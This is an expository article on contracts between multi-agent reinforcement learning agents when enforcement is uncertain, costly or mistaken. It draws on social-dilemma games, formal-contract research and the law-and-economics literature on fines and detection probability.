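# Contracts between learning agents when enforcement is uncertain, costly or mistaken

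## What do contracts achieve for learning agents when enforcement is perfect?

Reinforcement learning trains a program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward over time. When several agents learn in one environment, each agent's reward depends on what the others do. The usual model is a Markov game. At each step, every agent chooses an action, and these actions and the game's current state determine each agent's reward and the probability of each possible next state. Each agent maximises its own sum of rewards, discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1 for each step of delay.

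A social dilemma is a game in which agents who each pursue their own reward all end up with less than they could have had. Researchers first studied these dilemmas as small payoff tables, but in the last decade they have turned to Markov games. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (2025) notes that Markov games allow for degrees of cooperation, agents that see only part of the world, and choices whose consequences arrive much later.

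People often use contracts to deal with social dilemmas, and learning agents can too. Here, a contract is an agreement that all parties accept before play and that attaches payments or penalties to their later actions. A party breaches a contract when it violates the terms. The enforcer is whatever carries out the payments, which can be a program, an institution or the environment itself. Enforcement is perfect when every breach triggers the agreed payment, with no cost, delay or error. Nearly all the results on contracts between learning agents assume perfect enforcement, and they are the baseline for comparison when enforcement is weaker.

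### Adding a contract to a game

*Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022; presented at a conference in 2023) provides the basic construction, which adds a negotiation before any Markov game. One agent proposes a contract from a given set, called the contract space, and each of the other agents accepts or rejects it. If any agent rejects it, they play the original game unchanged. If all accept, they play the same game with the same actions, but the contract transfers reward between them at each step, depending on the state and everyone's actions.

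When the agents take joint action a in state s, a contract changes agent i's reward from rᵢ(s, a) to rᵢ(s, a) + tᵢ(s, a), where tᵢ is the transfer that the contract specifies. The transfers always sum to zero over the agents, so a contract can change the total reward only by changing how the agents behave.

The prisoner's dilemma is the simplest case, and we use Christoffersen and his co-authors' version throughout. Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect. Their contract has one clause, which requires an agent that defects to pay 1.5 to the other. If both defect, the payments cancel.

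| What the agents do | Rewards without a contract | Rewards with the contract |
|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | −1 each | −1 each |
| One cooperates, one defects | cooperator −3, defector 0 | cooperator −1.5, defector −1.5 |
| Both defect | −2 each | −2 each |

Without the contract, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does. Defecting yields 0 instead of −1 against a cooperator, and −2 instead of −3 against a defector. So both defect, and their rewards total −4, whereas mutual cooperation would have given them a total of −2. The difference of 2 is the cooperative gain, the extra total reward the agents get by cooperating rather than playing without a contract.

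With the contract in force, cooperation becomes dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the other agent does. Against a cooperator, cooperation now yields −1 and defection −1.5. Against a defector, cooperation yields −1.5 and defection −2. Without the contract, an agent gains 1 by defecting in either case, so any transfer above 1 would make cooperation dominant, while a smaller one would leave defection dominant.

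Both agents also have reason to sign. Each can foresee that a signed contract leads to mutual cooperation and a payoff of −1, while a refusal leads to mutual defection and −2. Reasoning backwards from the end of the game in this way yields a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent can gain by deviating alone at any possible point in the game, even one that actual play never reaches. The last condition rules out empty threats. An agent cannot secure better terms by threatening to defect under a signed contract, because defecting would only hurt it once the contract is in force.

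Cooperation could also become attractive if agents held shares in each other's rewards, with no conditions on anyone's behaviour. *Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* examines how large such an exchange must be to resolve a dilemma. In the game above, each agent would have to hand over more than a third of its reward in every outcome before cooperation became strictly dominant. Under the contract, no reward changes hands as long as both cooperate. The threat of a payment is enough to make them cooperate, provided they expect it to be carried out.

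### The theorem

The result for this one game holds much more widely. Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell proved that when the negotiation precedes a fully observable Markov game (one in which every agent sees the whole state), every subgame-perfect equilibrium is jointly optimal, provided that the contract space is rich enough. Jointly optimal means that the agents' total reward is as high as the original game permits. This is a stronger guarantee than many arrangements in game theory provide, since they make cooperation only one equilibrium among several and leave open whether the players will reach it.

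Let vᵢ be agent i's fallback, the reward it earns if the negotiation fails, and let W be the highest total reward the agents could reach together. The proposer can write a contract that prescribes a jointly optimal course of play and penalizes every departure so heavily that no agent gains by departing. An agent that earns at most R_max in a single step can earn at most R_max(1 + γ + γ² + …) = R_max/(1 − γ) over the whole game, so the theorem requires a contract space with penalties up to R_max/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, that is 100 times R_max.

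The other agents accept if the contract leaves them at least their fallback. The proposer, who makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer, has no reason to leave them more, and so it keeps W minus the sum of their fallbacks. Any contract that led to a total below W would shrink the proposer's own remainder. Its selfish interest and the common interest coincide, and it proposes the optimal plan. (A responder who gets exactly its fallback is indifferent and might refuse. But then the proposer would want to add some tiny sum, and a tinier one would always be better still, so there would be no best offer and no equilibrium. In equilibrium the indifferent responder accepts.)

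This is why the theorem needs a single proposer who stands to gain from whatever total the contract achieves. It also means that the theorem covers the total but not how the agents divide it. In the prisoner's dilemma with an unrestricted contract space, the proposer could demand that the other agent pay it 1 while both cooperate. The other agent would then get −2, the same as its fallback, and the proposer would get 0. The total would be the optimal −2, but the proposer would take the entire gain from cooperation. The split in the table is equal because the narrow contract space contains no payment between cooperators. Researchers have since studied distribution in its own right, for instance in *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), which is about learning contracts that are fair to agents of different kinds.

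A contract space containing every possible transfer rule is far too large to search. The theorem also holds on a smaller space if deviations are also detectable, meaning that an agent's departure from the optimal plan changes something the contract can depend on. The full contract space always meets this condition, because transfers there may depend on the state and on every agent's action. In *Formal contracts mitigate social dilemmas in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, the journal version of the work, Haupt, Christoffersen and colleagues (2024) also show that richer contract spaces lead to higher total reward. This result is weaker, but it applies to contract spaces in general, even when agents see only part of the state.

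### What trained agents did

Equilibrium analysis assumes that agents already know the consequences of every choice, but learning agents have to discover them. Contracts make this harder because a contract's value depends on how the agents will behave under it. Early in training they behave badly under any contract, so a good proposal looks no better than a poor one. The agents reject it and never get the experience they need to learn its value.

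As a remedy, Christoffersen and his co-authors propose a training method called Multi-Objective Contract Augmentation Learning, or MOCA, which trains agents to play under contracts before it trains them to negotiate. In the first phase, the method draws contracts at random from the contract space, imposes them, and trains the agents to play well under whichever contract is in force. In the second phase, it freezes that behaviour and trains the agents to propose, accept and reject contracts. By then, each agent can judge an offer by what really happens under it.

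The authors tested this on single-move games, including the prisoner's dilemma, and on three kinds of simulated world. In Cleanup, a model of pollution, apples grow only while somebody clears waste from a river, and clearing waste earns the cleaner nothing. In Harvest, a model of a common resource, apples grow back only where enough of them remain, so overpicking depletes the orchard. The third world simulates traffic. The contract spaces were small and designed by hand, each with one adjustable payment. In Cleanup, the others reward an agent for clearing waste, and in Harvest, an agent that picks in a sparse patch compensates the rest.

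Agents with contracts reached higher total reward than self-interested agents without them, in both the simple games and the dynamic worlds. These results date from 2022 to 2024 and come from small simulations with few agents. Christoffersen's 2024 thesis, *Mitigating Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Formal Contracting*, leaves larger groups of agents to future work. The hand-made contract spaces also partly explain the gains, because in each world a person had already worked out which behaviour should trigger a transfer of reward. The agents had to learn how large the transfer should be and whether to accept it.

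In *Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues (2024) let a program learn the conditions for payment as well. Their setting differs in that a principal, an outside party with its own money, pays the agents, and the agents never pay fines. They tested it on the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent collect red and blue coins on a 7-by-7 grid for 50 steps. Each agent values coins of its own colour five times as much as the other coins, so the pair does best when each leaves the other's coins alone. The learned payments came close to the equilibrium that theory predicts. A simpler hand-coded scheme, modelled on the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues, reached a significantly lower total reward for the same amount of subsidy. The choice of contract space can therefore substantially reduce total reward even when every payment goes through.

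### Where perfect enforcement enters

In all of this, a line of code enforces the contract by adding the transfer tᵢ to the reward rᵢ. It uses the true state and actions, so it never misses a defection or mistakes cooperation for one. Enforcement uses up no reward, and an agent that owes a transfer can always make it. Christoffersen and colleagues build this into their definition of a contract, in which agents voluntarily agree to "binding transfers of reward, under pre-specified conditions".

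"Binding" here describes the transfers, and the agents remain free to defect after signing. Defecting is a breach in the sense used here, but an agent that breaches cannot escape the payment. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent would gain only 1 by defecting and would have to pay 1.5, so no agent defects.

Enforcement is also certain during MOCA's training. The agents learn how to behave under contracts that always take effect, so they have no chance to learn what they would gain from a breach when the payment might not arrive. The equilibrium analysis cannot show whether such agents would notice a weaker enforcer, or how fast.

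A stricter way to enforce a contract is to make breach impossible. The environment masks every action except the promised one, so the agent's policy cannot select anything else. Hughes and colleagues used masks in their experiments on alliances between agents. In *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a contract gives each agent a safety obligation, and a small automaton tracks whether the agent is still meeting it. A mask derived from the contract limits which actions the agent can choose.

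With masks, neither the size of the penalty nor the strength of the temptation affects compliance. This suits safety rules, which an agent should not be able to break at any price. But masking requires control over what the agent can do, which two firms that deploy agents against each other will rarely have. A mask also gives the agent no incentive to comply, so if the mask fails, only the original game remains, and in the prisoner's dilemma that game favours defection. An unreliable penalty still provides some deterrent, so the question of partial enforcement is mostly about payments.

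### Work since 2024

More recent work on learned contracts changes who designs the contract and how, but mostly still assumes perfect enforcement. *Algorithmic Contract Design with Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Molina Concha, Park and colleagues, 2026) returns to Cleanup with five agents that harvest apples. A principal may recruit up to five more agents to clean, and sets a tax that moves part of the harvesters' reward to the cleaners. The harvesters cannot avoid this tax. Evaluating each candidate contract requires a full round of training, so the paper uses a search method that needs only 20 evaluations per run. The best contract it found recruits all five cleaners at a tax parameter of 0.04. With this very small transfer, the harvesters' return rises from 30.27 to 49.96, while the cleaners receive 0.28, barely above the zero at which they would decline to join.

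*Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* follows the same pattern, with enforcement applied to the principal. An agent may reject a contract it expects to lose by. If it accepts, it receives a payment that is a linear function of the rewards. Payments go only to the agent, so it has no fine to evade. The principal could cheat only by withholding what it owes, and the setup requires it to pay. In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (Wyse, Bustos and colleagues, 2026), contracts between language-model agents also execute automatically, although in one variant another language model must first interpret what the parties agreed.

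The principal-agent models come close to imperfect enforcement in one respect, because the principal sees the outcome but not the agent's action. In an example from Ivanov and colleagues, the agent can make an effort at a cost of 0.8, which produces the outcome the principal wants with probability 0.9. Without the effort, the probability is 0.1. If the example is treated as a single step, the principal must offer a payment b for the good outcome such that 0.9b − 0.8 is at least 0.1b, and the smallest such payment is b = 1. An agent that makes the effort then still goes unpaid one time in ten, and one that doesn't is paid equally often. For the agent, this is much like having an enforcer who makes mistakes. (The contract is still worth offering, since the good outcome is worth 14/9 to the principal, who nets 0.5 with the payment and about 0.16 without it.) However, the errors lie in the link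 between action and outcome, and the principal accounts for them when setting the payment. Once the outcome is known, the contract is always enforced.

### Ways for enforcement to fall short

Outside a simulation, an enforcer can miss a breach or penalise a party that kept to the contract, and somebody may have to pay for inspection, a judge or debt collection. We give each of these problems a symbol and take the values for perfect enforcement from the prisoner's dilemma.

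| Symbol | Meaning | Value with perfect enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| g | Temptation: what a party gains from a breach, before any penalty | 1 |
| θ | Penalty: the reward a party loses when a breach is enforced; the other party receives it unless the text states that it is destroyed | 1.5 |
| p | Enforcement probability: the chance that a breach triggers the agreed payment or penalty | 1 |
| q | Wrongful penalty rate: the chance that a party that complied is penalised all the same | 0 |
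| k | Enforcement cost: what someone must pay to check for a breach or to have the contract enforced | 0 |

The temptation g is part of the game, the penalty θ is part of the contract, and the other three parameters describe the enforcer. Here g equals 1 whether the other agent cooperates or defects, so under perfect enforcement cooperation is dominant exactly when θ is greater than g.

Agreements can also hold without an enforcer. In a relational contract, the parties keep their word because they would lose their future dealings with each other if they breached. How much they would lose depends on their fallback, which is what they earn after cooperation breaks down. In the prisoner's dilemma, that is −2 per round for each agent, compared with −1 while cooperation lasts. Less is at stake in the single-round contract. If its partner cooperates, an agent earns −1 by complying and −1.5 by breaching,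 so complying remains better only if imperfect enforcement raises the payoff from breaching by less than 0.5.

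## How much cooperation survives when only some breaches are caught?

Suppose the enforcer catches each breach with probability p and otherwise does nothing. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent whose partner cooperates gains 1 by breaching and expects to lose 1.5p. Complying remains the better choice as long as 1.5p is at least 1, which means p must be at least 2/3. For any temptation g and penalty θ, the condition is

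pθ ≥ g.

In words, the expected penalty must be at least as large as the temptation. (At exact equality the agent is indifferent, and the convention here is that it complies.)

The condition comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, treated an offence as an ordinary choice under risk. Someone who would gain Y from an offence and lose f if convicted, with probability p of conviction, has an expected utility of pU(Y − f) + (1 − p)U(Y). They offend if this exceeds the utility they could get by using the same time and resources elsewhere. If they are risk-neutral, meaning that only the average payoff matters, the expression reduces to Y − pf. Replacing f with θ and taking compliance as the alternative gives the condition above. Standard reinforcement learners are risk-neutral because they maximise an expected sum of rewards.

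### All or nothing in the prisoner's dilemma

When the partner defects, complying is again better if p is above 2/3. An agent that complies gets −3 + 1.5p, because it is compensated only if the enforcer catches the partner. If it breaches too, it gets −2, because the two expected payments cancel.

So above 2/3 cooperation is dominant and the agents keep the whole cooperative gain of 2. Below 2/3 defection is dominant and they lose all of it. No value of p leaves them with half. An enforcer that catches 70% of breaches does as well as a perfect one, and an enforcer that catches 65% does no better than none at all. Agents who foresee this have no reason to care whether they sign, because they expect −2 either way. (Their luck may differ. If the enforcer catches only one of two breaches, the unlucky agent ends up with −3.5 and the other with −0.5.)

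Let p be the probability that a breach is penalised, g the gain from breaching and θ the penalty. Cooperation fails once p drops below g/θ. If g = 1, a contract with θ = 1.1 fails below p = 0.91, while one with θ = 3 holds down to p = 1/3. Under perfect enforcement, a proposer has no reason to prefer one contract to the other, because nobody breaches and so nobody pays the penalty. Agents trained under perfect enforcement could therefore settle on a penalty barely above 1, and a small drop in p would then end their cooperation.

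### A weak enforcer is equivalent to a smaller contract

The same reasoning extends to any Markov game. If the enforcer carries out each transfer tᵢ with probability p, independently at each step, agent i's expected reward at a step is rᵢ + ptᵢ, the same as under a perfectly enforced contract with every transfer multiplied by p. The transfers do not affect the state of the game, and past failures do not help predict future ones, so any given course of play yields each agent the same expected return under both contracts. Risk-neutral agents therefore have the same best replies and the same equilibria under both.

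The proof of the optimality theorem in *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2023, conference version) needs fines of R_max/(1 − γ). If enforcement works only with probability p, a fine of R_max/(p(1 − γ)) has the same effect. For γ = 0.99, the fine rises from 100 times R_max to 200 times when p is 1/2, and to 10,000 times when p is 1/100. If the contract space allows fines that large, the theorem still holds, and every subgame-perfect equilibrium is jointly optimal. The proposer in the proof takes its profit through a payment at signing, and if that payment is equally unreliable, it must also grow by a factor of 1/p.

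In theory, larger fines can make up for poor detection without leaving the parties worse off. Nobody breaches in equilibrium, so nobody pays the fines, as long as the enforcer never penalises a party that complied.

But a learning agent sees individual rewards and has to estimate the average from them. Becker notes that the punishment's standard deviation divided by its mean is √((1 − p)/p), which is zero at p = 1 and grows without limit as p approaches zero. Take p = 0.02 and θ = 75, which again gives an expected penalty of 1.5. An agent that breaches 50 times during training has a 36% chance of never being penalized. In that case, all its experience suggests that a breach is worth 1 and carries no penalty. The equilibrium analysis assumes that agents know p, but learning agents have to estimate it, which takes longer when penalties are rarer.

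### Capped penalties

The experiments used much smaller contract spaces than the theorem. In the two-agent prisoner's dilemma that Christoffersen and colleagues used for training, the payoffs were shifted but the temptation was still 1, and θ could be at most 2. In Harvest, an agent paid up to 10 for picking an apple in a sparse patch. An apple is worth 1, so at the maximum payment, p = 0.1 would be enough to cancel the immediate gain from picking it.

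Their public goods game shows how the required p depends on the size of the group. Each of N agents invests an amount aᵢ between 0 and 1. The investments earn 20%, and the agents share the proceeds equally, so agent i receives (1.2/N)Σaⱼ − aᵢ. If everyone invests 1, everyone earns 0.2. But an agent that invests 1 gets back only 1.2/N of it, and so gains 1 − 1.2/N by keeping the money. The contract makes each agent pay θ(1 − aᵢ) to the others, with θ capped at 1.2. An agent that invests nothing pays the full θ, so the condition for cooperation is

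p × 1.2 ≥ 1 − 1.2/N, or p ≥ 5/6 − 1/N.

| Game | Temptation g | Largest penalty θ | Required p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma, running example | 1 | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, two-agent experiment | 1 | 2 | 0.50 |
| Public goods, 2 agents | 0.40 | 1.2 | 0.33 |
| Public goods, 4 agents | 0.70 | 1.2 | 0.58 |
| Public goods, 8 agents | 0.85 | 1.2 | 0.71 |

In a larger group, each agent gets back less of what it puts in, so the temptation rises while the cap stays the same. The required probability more than doubles between two agents and eight, and it approaches 0.83 in very large groups. The cap would have to rise to 2.55 for eight agents to tolerate as weak an enforcer as two can. With perfect enforcement, a cap of 1.2 is enough for a group of any size. These thresholds follow from the payoffs. Christoffersen and colleagues trained agents only with p = 1, so nobody has yet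 checked the thresholds against the behaviour of trained agents in these games.

The loss of cooperation is again sudden, because the gain from withholding and the penalty for it are both proportional to the amount withheld. If withholding a little is worthwhile, withholding everything is better still.

### Agents with different temptations

The sudden collapse depends on all agents having the same temptation to defect. To see what happens when temptations differ, we can split the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma into parts. Each agent starts from −3, receives 2 if its partner cooperates, and gains 1 if it defects. An agent that cooperates therefore gives up g = 1 and gives its partner 2.

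Suppose the temptation g is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 across a population, and agents are paired under the usual contract with θ = 1.5. The average temptation is still 1, so full cooperation is worth as much on average as before, and every agent still does at least as well by signing as by not signing. But each agent breaches when its own temptation exceeds the expected penalty, so as p falls, the agents with the highest g breach first.

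| p | Gain kept if g = 1 for everyone | Agents that comply if g varies | Gain kept if g varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.9 | 100% | 85% | 91% |
| 0.7 | 100% | 55% | 67% |
| 0.6 | 0% | 40% | 52% |
| 0.5 | 0% | 25% | 34% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Variation in temptation makes the group's cooperation more fragile when enforcement is good and more robust when it is poor. The total gain from cooperation shrinks more slowly than the number of compliers, because the agents with the highest temptation g drop out first, and an agent's cooperation adds 2 − g to the total.

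An enforcer that doesn't know the temptations can base the penalty on the harm. In their encyclopedia article *Law, Public Enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) give h/p as the best fine for a fixed p, where h is the harm the act causes. The expected fine then equals the harm, so people commit the act only if they gain more from it than others lose. A breach in the prisoner's dilemma deprives the partner of 2, so θ = 2/p, or 2.5 when p is 0.8. Any agent with a temptation below 2 would comply. An agent with a higher temptation would breach despite the penalty, and this would raise the total reward because the agent would have lost more by cooperating than its partner gained. The smaller penalty g/p is enough only when the designer knows g.

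### Risk and lasting failures

The equivalence between a weak enforcer and a smaller contract also depends on agents being risk-neutral. Becker showed that raising the punishment by some percentage deters risk-averse people more than raising the probability of punishment by the same percentage. The opposite is true for people who like risk, and the two changes deter risk-neutral people equally. Under the contract with θ = 1.5, a risk-neutral agent facing a cooperating partner complies whenever p is above 0.67. The threshold falls to 0.49 for a risk-averse agent whose utility from a reward x is −e^(−x), and rises to 0.81 for a risk-loving agent with utility e^x.

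Suppose instead that the enforcer goes down for long stretches, as a crashed server might, and the agents can see when it is down. During an outage the expected penalty is zero, however large a penalty θ the contract sets, so the agents defect. The rest of the time they cooperate, provided that θ is above 1. If the enforcer works for a fraction p of the time, the agents keep a fraction p of the gain. With θ = 1.5 and p = 0.9, this is worse than independent failures, under which they would have kept the whole gain. With p = 0.5 it is better, because under independent failures they would have kept none of it.

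An agent can discover a hidden, lasting fault in enforcement by breaching the contract. Consider a repeated prisoner's dilemma with discount factor γ = 0.99, where the enforcer either always works, with probability p, or never does, so one breach reveals which. If the partner kept cooperating regardless, the test would be worthwhile for any p below about 0.995, because an enforcer that never works would let the agent gain an extra 1 at every later step. But the partner would normally notice that its compensation had not arrived and could stop cooperating. That threat, which comes from the relationship between the agents rather than from the enforcer, makes the test much less attractive.

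### Can severity replace detection?

A risk-neutral agent responds only to the expected penalty pθ, so a heavy penalty that is rarely imposed can deter as well as a light one that is imposed often. For example, a contract with θ = 12 and p = 0.1 has the same expected penalty, 1.2, as one with θ = 1.5 and p = 0.8. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, society loses least by pushing p towards zero and making the punishment severe enough to compensate, because catching offenders requires police and courts, while raising a fine costs almost nothing. He thought this saving might explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries punished offenders so harshly and caught so few.

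Becker acknowledged that juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is extreme, and that people may object when two offenders who did the same thing fare so differently. He also cited estimates for seven felonies in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had a stronger effect on crime than the severity of the sentence. He took this as a sign that offenders like risk, in which case a very low probability of conviction is no longer the best policy. But offenders may instead underestimate a risk they have rarely met, as the agent that breached 50 times without a penalty did.

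#### Limited wealth

Offenders can't pay more than they have, so in Polinsky and Shavell's version of the argument the fine rises only to the highest feasible level, and p, the probability of being caught, falls only as far as that fine allows. They recommend fines until the offender's wealth runs out, then imprisonment if the harm is serious enough. *The Optimal Use of Fines and Imprisonment* (1984) had already analysed both penalties for groups with different wealth.

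A contract can penalize an agent only up to the amount it can lose, such as a deposit. If the deposit is B and the gain from a breach is g, deterring the breach requires the probability of catching it, p, to be at least g/B. At p = 0.25, a deposit of 5 deters a breach in the prisoner's dilemma but a deposit of 3 does not, so the same enforcer can deter one party but not the other.

If agents can only pay out of what they earn, raising the penalty also fails to restore the optimality theorem's general guarantee. The theorem's penalty already equals the most that an agent could earn in the entire game, and any p below 1 requires a larger one. Most games need a much smaller penalty, as the table of thresholds shows.

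#### Risk borne by those who breach

Becker thought risk aversion strengthened the case for severity, since a heavy punishment deters risk-averse people more than its average cost would suggest. Polinsky and Shavell (1979), in *The Optimal Tradeoff Between the Probability and Magnitude of Fines*, reached the opposite view because they counted everyone's expected utility, including offenders', whereas Becker counted lost income. If the fine rises and p, the probability of being caught, falls so that deterrence stays constant, risk-averse offenders pay less on average but suffer more from the uncertainty. The lost fine revenue can then outweigh the saving on enforcement, and the best fine may be well below the maximum.

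This objection does not apply to the prisoner's dilemma when all agents have the same temptation, because above the critical probability nobody breaches and so nobody bears any risk. It matters in the mixed population, where some agents sign and breach anyway. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) examines acts that society would like to stop altogether but cannot afford to. People who are still willing to offend bear the risk of the fine, and reducing their number can be worthwhile simply because fewer people then bear that risk.

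#### Small breaches and large ones

If every breach carries the maximum penalty, an agent that has decided to breach has no reason to limit the breach. Economists call the incentive to choose the lesser offence marginal deterrence. The public goods contract provides it because the payment θ(1 − aᵢ) grows with the shortfall. Suppose one of eight agents can invest at most 0.9, and p is 0.8. Each unit it withholds gains it 0.85 and costs it 0.96 in expected payments, so it invests the 0.9. If any shortfall triggered a flat penalty of 1.2, the agent would face the same expected penalty however much it invested, and it would gain 0.765 by investing nothing instead of 0.9.

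The contract in the proof of the optimality theorem imposes a flat fine for every departure from the plan, whatever its size. This is harmless in equilibrium, where nobody departs from the plan. But it gives agents that explore or make mistakes no reason to keep their mistakes small.

Polinsky and Shavell point out that graded penalties have a drawback when the largest penalty is capped, because a schedule steep enough to discourage the worst acts may leave the penalties for minor ones too low to deter them. They also consider an enforcer who monitors for many kinds of violation at once, as a traffic officer does. The probability of detection, p, is then the same for every violation, so the best fine for an act that does harm h is h/p, and only the most harmful acts should carry the maximum. Similar reasoning applies to a program that monitors all clauses of a contract at the same rate.

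#### Agents that hide their breaches

So far only the enforcer has determined p, but an agent may be able to lower it. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, analysed offenders who can spend resources to reduce their chance of being caught. He found that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best, because offenders spend resources to avoid it.

Suppose, for example, that an agent in the prisoner's dilemma can spend x on concealment to multiply p by e^(−5x), so that spending 0.2 cuts the chance of detection to 37% of its original level. Under a contract with θ = 1.5 and p = 0.8, the expected penalty of 1.2 would deter a breach if the agent could not conceal it. With concealment, the agent does best to spend 0.36, which lowers p to 0.13. Concealment and the remaining expected penalty together reduce its payoff by 0.56, so it still gains 0.44 by breaching.

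If the penalty θ is quadrupled to 6, the agent still breaches, and it spends 0.64 on concealment instead of 0.36. The penalty goes to the other party, but money spent on concealment is lost to both. The agent complies only when θ reaches nearly 14, compared with 1.25 if it could not hide. Raising p from 0.8 to 1 would not be enough either, since in this example p and θ matter only through their product. Making concealment more expensive would work better. If lowering p by the same proportion cost four times as much, the original penalty of 1.5 would again be enough.

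## How do reinforcement learners respond to penalties they can avoid by not signing?

An agent can avoid penalties by refusing a contract instead of signing it and hiding its breaches. An agent that foresees the consequences of signing refuses only contracts that would leave it worse off. A learning agent instead judges contracts by what happened after it signed them, which early in training is mostly penalties.

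Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2020) ran into this problem in *Learning to Resolve Alliance Dilemmas in Many-Player Zero-Sum Games* when they trained agents on contracts that the agents could break. They had already trained agents in the same game on contracts they could not break. Together, the two experiments come closest to comparing forced compliance with compliance under threat of a penalty.

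### The Gifting game

Three players each start with five chips of their own colour. They take turns, and each turn a player must give one of these chips to another player or discard it. The game ends after 15 turns, when nobody has any chips of their own colour left. The player with the most chips gets a reward of 1, split equally if there is a tie, and the others get nothing.

Giving a chip away only helps a rival, so in equilibrium everyone always discards and all three players tie, with 1/3 each. Two players who exchanged chips would do better, because they would tie ahead of the third and get 1/2 each. But each could do better still by taking the other's chips and discarding its own, since a lead of one chip wins the whole prize. Hughes and his co-authors call this an alliance dilemma. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, the rewards always total 1, so the two allies together gain 1/3, all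 of it from the third player. Because cooperation doesn't change the total reward, the researchers measure it by counting gifts and discards.

Agents that learned independently, without contracts, soon stopped giving and ended in a three-way tie. When one of them was replaced with a program that copied another player's behaviour, so that any gift was sure to be returned, the copied player learned to give and the pair reached the two-way tie. The learning method could therefore find cooperation with a reliable partner, but three agents learning together did not become reliable partners for each other.

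### Contracts that agents cannot break

In the first version of the contracts, each agent can make an offer at every timestep, naming a partner, an action for the partner and an action for itself. If two agents make matching offers, an action mask forces both to do as they promised. Each agent's neural network has one output for moves in the game and another for contract offers, both trained on the game's rewards.

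When two agents could make contracts and the third could not, the two consistently tied for first place and left the third with nothing. When all three could, their rewards fluctuated throughout training as they competed for a place in the winning pair. Over time, they signed more contracts and discarded fewer chips. In 50 games after training, agents that signed more contracts to exchange gifts tended to finish with more chips.

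### Contracts that agents can break

In the second version, agents sign contracts in the same way, but nothing forces them to perform. Each has six timesteps, or about two turns per player, to take the promised action. An agent that fails to do so receives a penalty of 1, which does not go to its partner. Once an agent has kept or broken its contract, it may sign another.

A penalty of 1 is large in this game. If two allies have matched each other gift for gift and one withholds the last gift it promised, that ally wins alone and gets 1 instead of 1/2. The temptation g is therefore 1/2, and the penalty θ is twice as large. By the condition pθ ≥ g, the enforcer could miss up to half of such breaches before they became profitable. In the experiment it missed none, so the study tests weaker compulsion but not imperfect detection.

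#### Why learners refuse to sign

An agent can avoid a penalty for breaking contracts either by keeping them or by signing none. At first it moves randomly, so it keeps a contract only by luck and learns that signing leads to losses. Hughes and colleagues explain that by the time the agent is competent enough to keep its promises, it has settled on never offering a contract.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how large this early bias can be. Two agents that choose at random earn −1.5 each on average. If they sign a contract with θ = 1.5 and the penalty is destroyed, each still breaches half the time, so its average reward falls to −2.25. Refusing looks better by 0.75, although agents that had learned to comply would earn 1 more by signing than by refusing.

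If the penalty goes to the partner instead, two random players still average −1.5 under the contract, because each receives as much as it pays. Paying penalties to the injured party, as the contracts of Christoffersen and colleagues do, therefore removes this bias. But an agent that learns to comply more slowly than its partner still pays more than it receives and can still learn to refuse.

#### Forced offers

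The remedy, called a trembling hand, is to make agents sign by accident. At each timestep, the program looks for two agents that have no contract, picks a random contract between them, and makes each of them offer it with a probability of at least 0.5. If the two draws are independent, the contract takes effect at least a quarter of the time. The agents can no longer escape penalties by declining, so they learn to keep their contracts. As they do, they stop treating signing as dangerous. The experiments also included games without forced offers, which were excluded from training, to measure what the agents would sign by choice.

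Like the trembling hand, the MOCA method in *Formal Contracts Mitigate Social Dilemmas in Multi-Agent RL* imposes contracts on agents, but it does so in a separate first phase. With a trembling hand, agents learn to keep contracts while they are also learning to choose them.

#### What the agents did

At first the agents discarded their chips and signed contracts in which both parties promised to discard. Such a contract is safe because it obliges an agent to do only what it would have done anyway. Later they discovered contracts to exchange gifts, and from then on competed to form alliances in which two agents got 1/2 each and the third got nothing.

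The agents facing penalties gave fewer gifts than agents forced to comply. According to the paper, this is "likely" because agents did not always keep their contracts, so some of the original fear and greed remained. A typical breach lost an agent more than it gained, so the breaches probably reflect imperfect learning more than a correct judgement that breaking a contract is worthwhile.

The two experiments also used different training settings, which weakens the comparison. The learning rate rose from about 0.0008 to 0.0027, and the bonus that encourages agents to vary their moves nearly tripled. Agents that act more randomly break more promises, so the larger bonus alone could have reduced gift-giving. The experiment shows that agents can learn to form alliances under penalties they could have avoided, but it doesn't measure how much cooperation is lost when penalties replace masks.

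### Varying the penalty but not the probability

Later work on agreements between learning agents has mostly assumed that breaches are always detected. In *Learning to Negotiate via Voluntary Commitment* (2025), agents learn separate policies for proposing a joint plan, committing to it and acting. A commitment takes effect only if every agent agrees, and the environment then enforces it.

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Global Climate Policy Cooperation* (2026) comes closer. Its agents make bilateral agreements on cutting methane emissions. In each proposal, an agent promises one level of effort and requests another, and both levels can be 0, 0.5 or 1. An agent pays a fixed penalty if its effort falls below the highest level it has accepted. Some agreements set the penalty at zero, to test whether agents can learn to collaborate without it.

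This design varies the size of the contract's penalty, θ, while the probability of enforcement, p, stays at 1. It can partly stand in for unreliable enforcement because, for risk-neutral agents, a less likely penalty is equivalent to a smaller one. The experiment can show when the expected penalty becomes too small, but not how agents cope when they must infer it from a few large losses.

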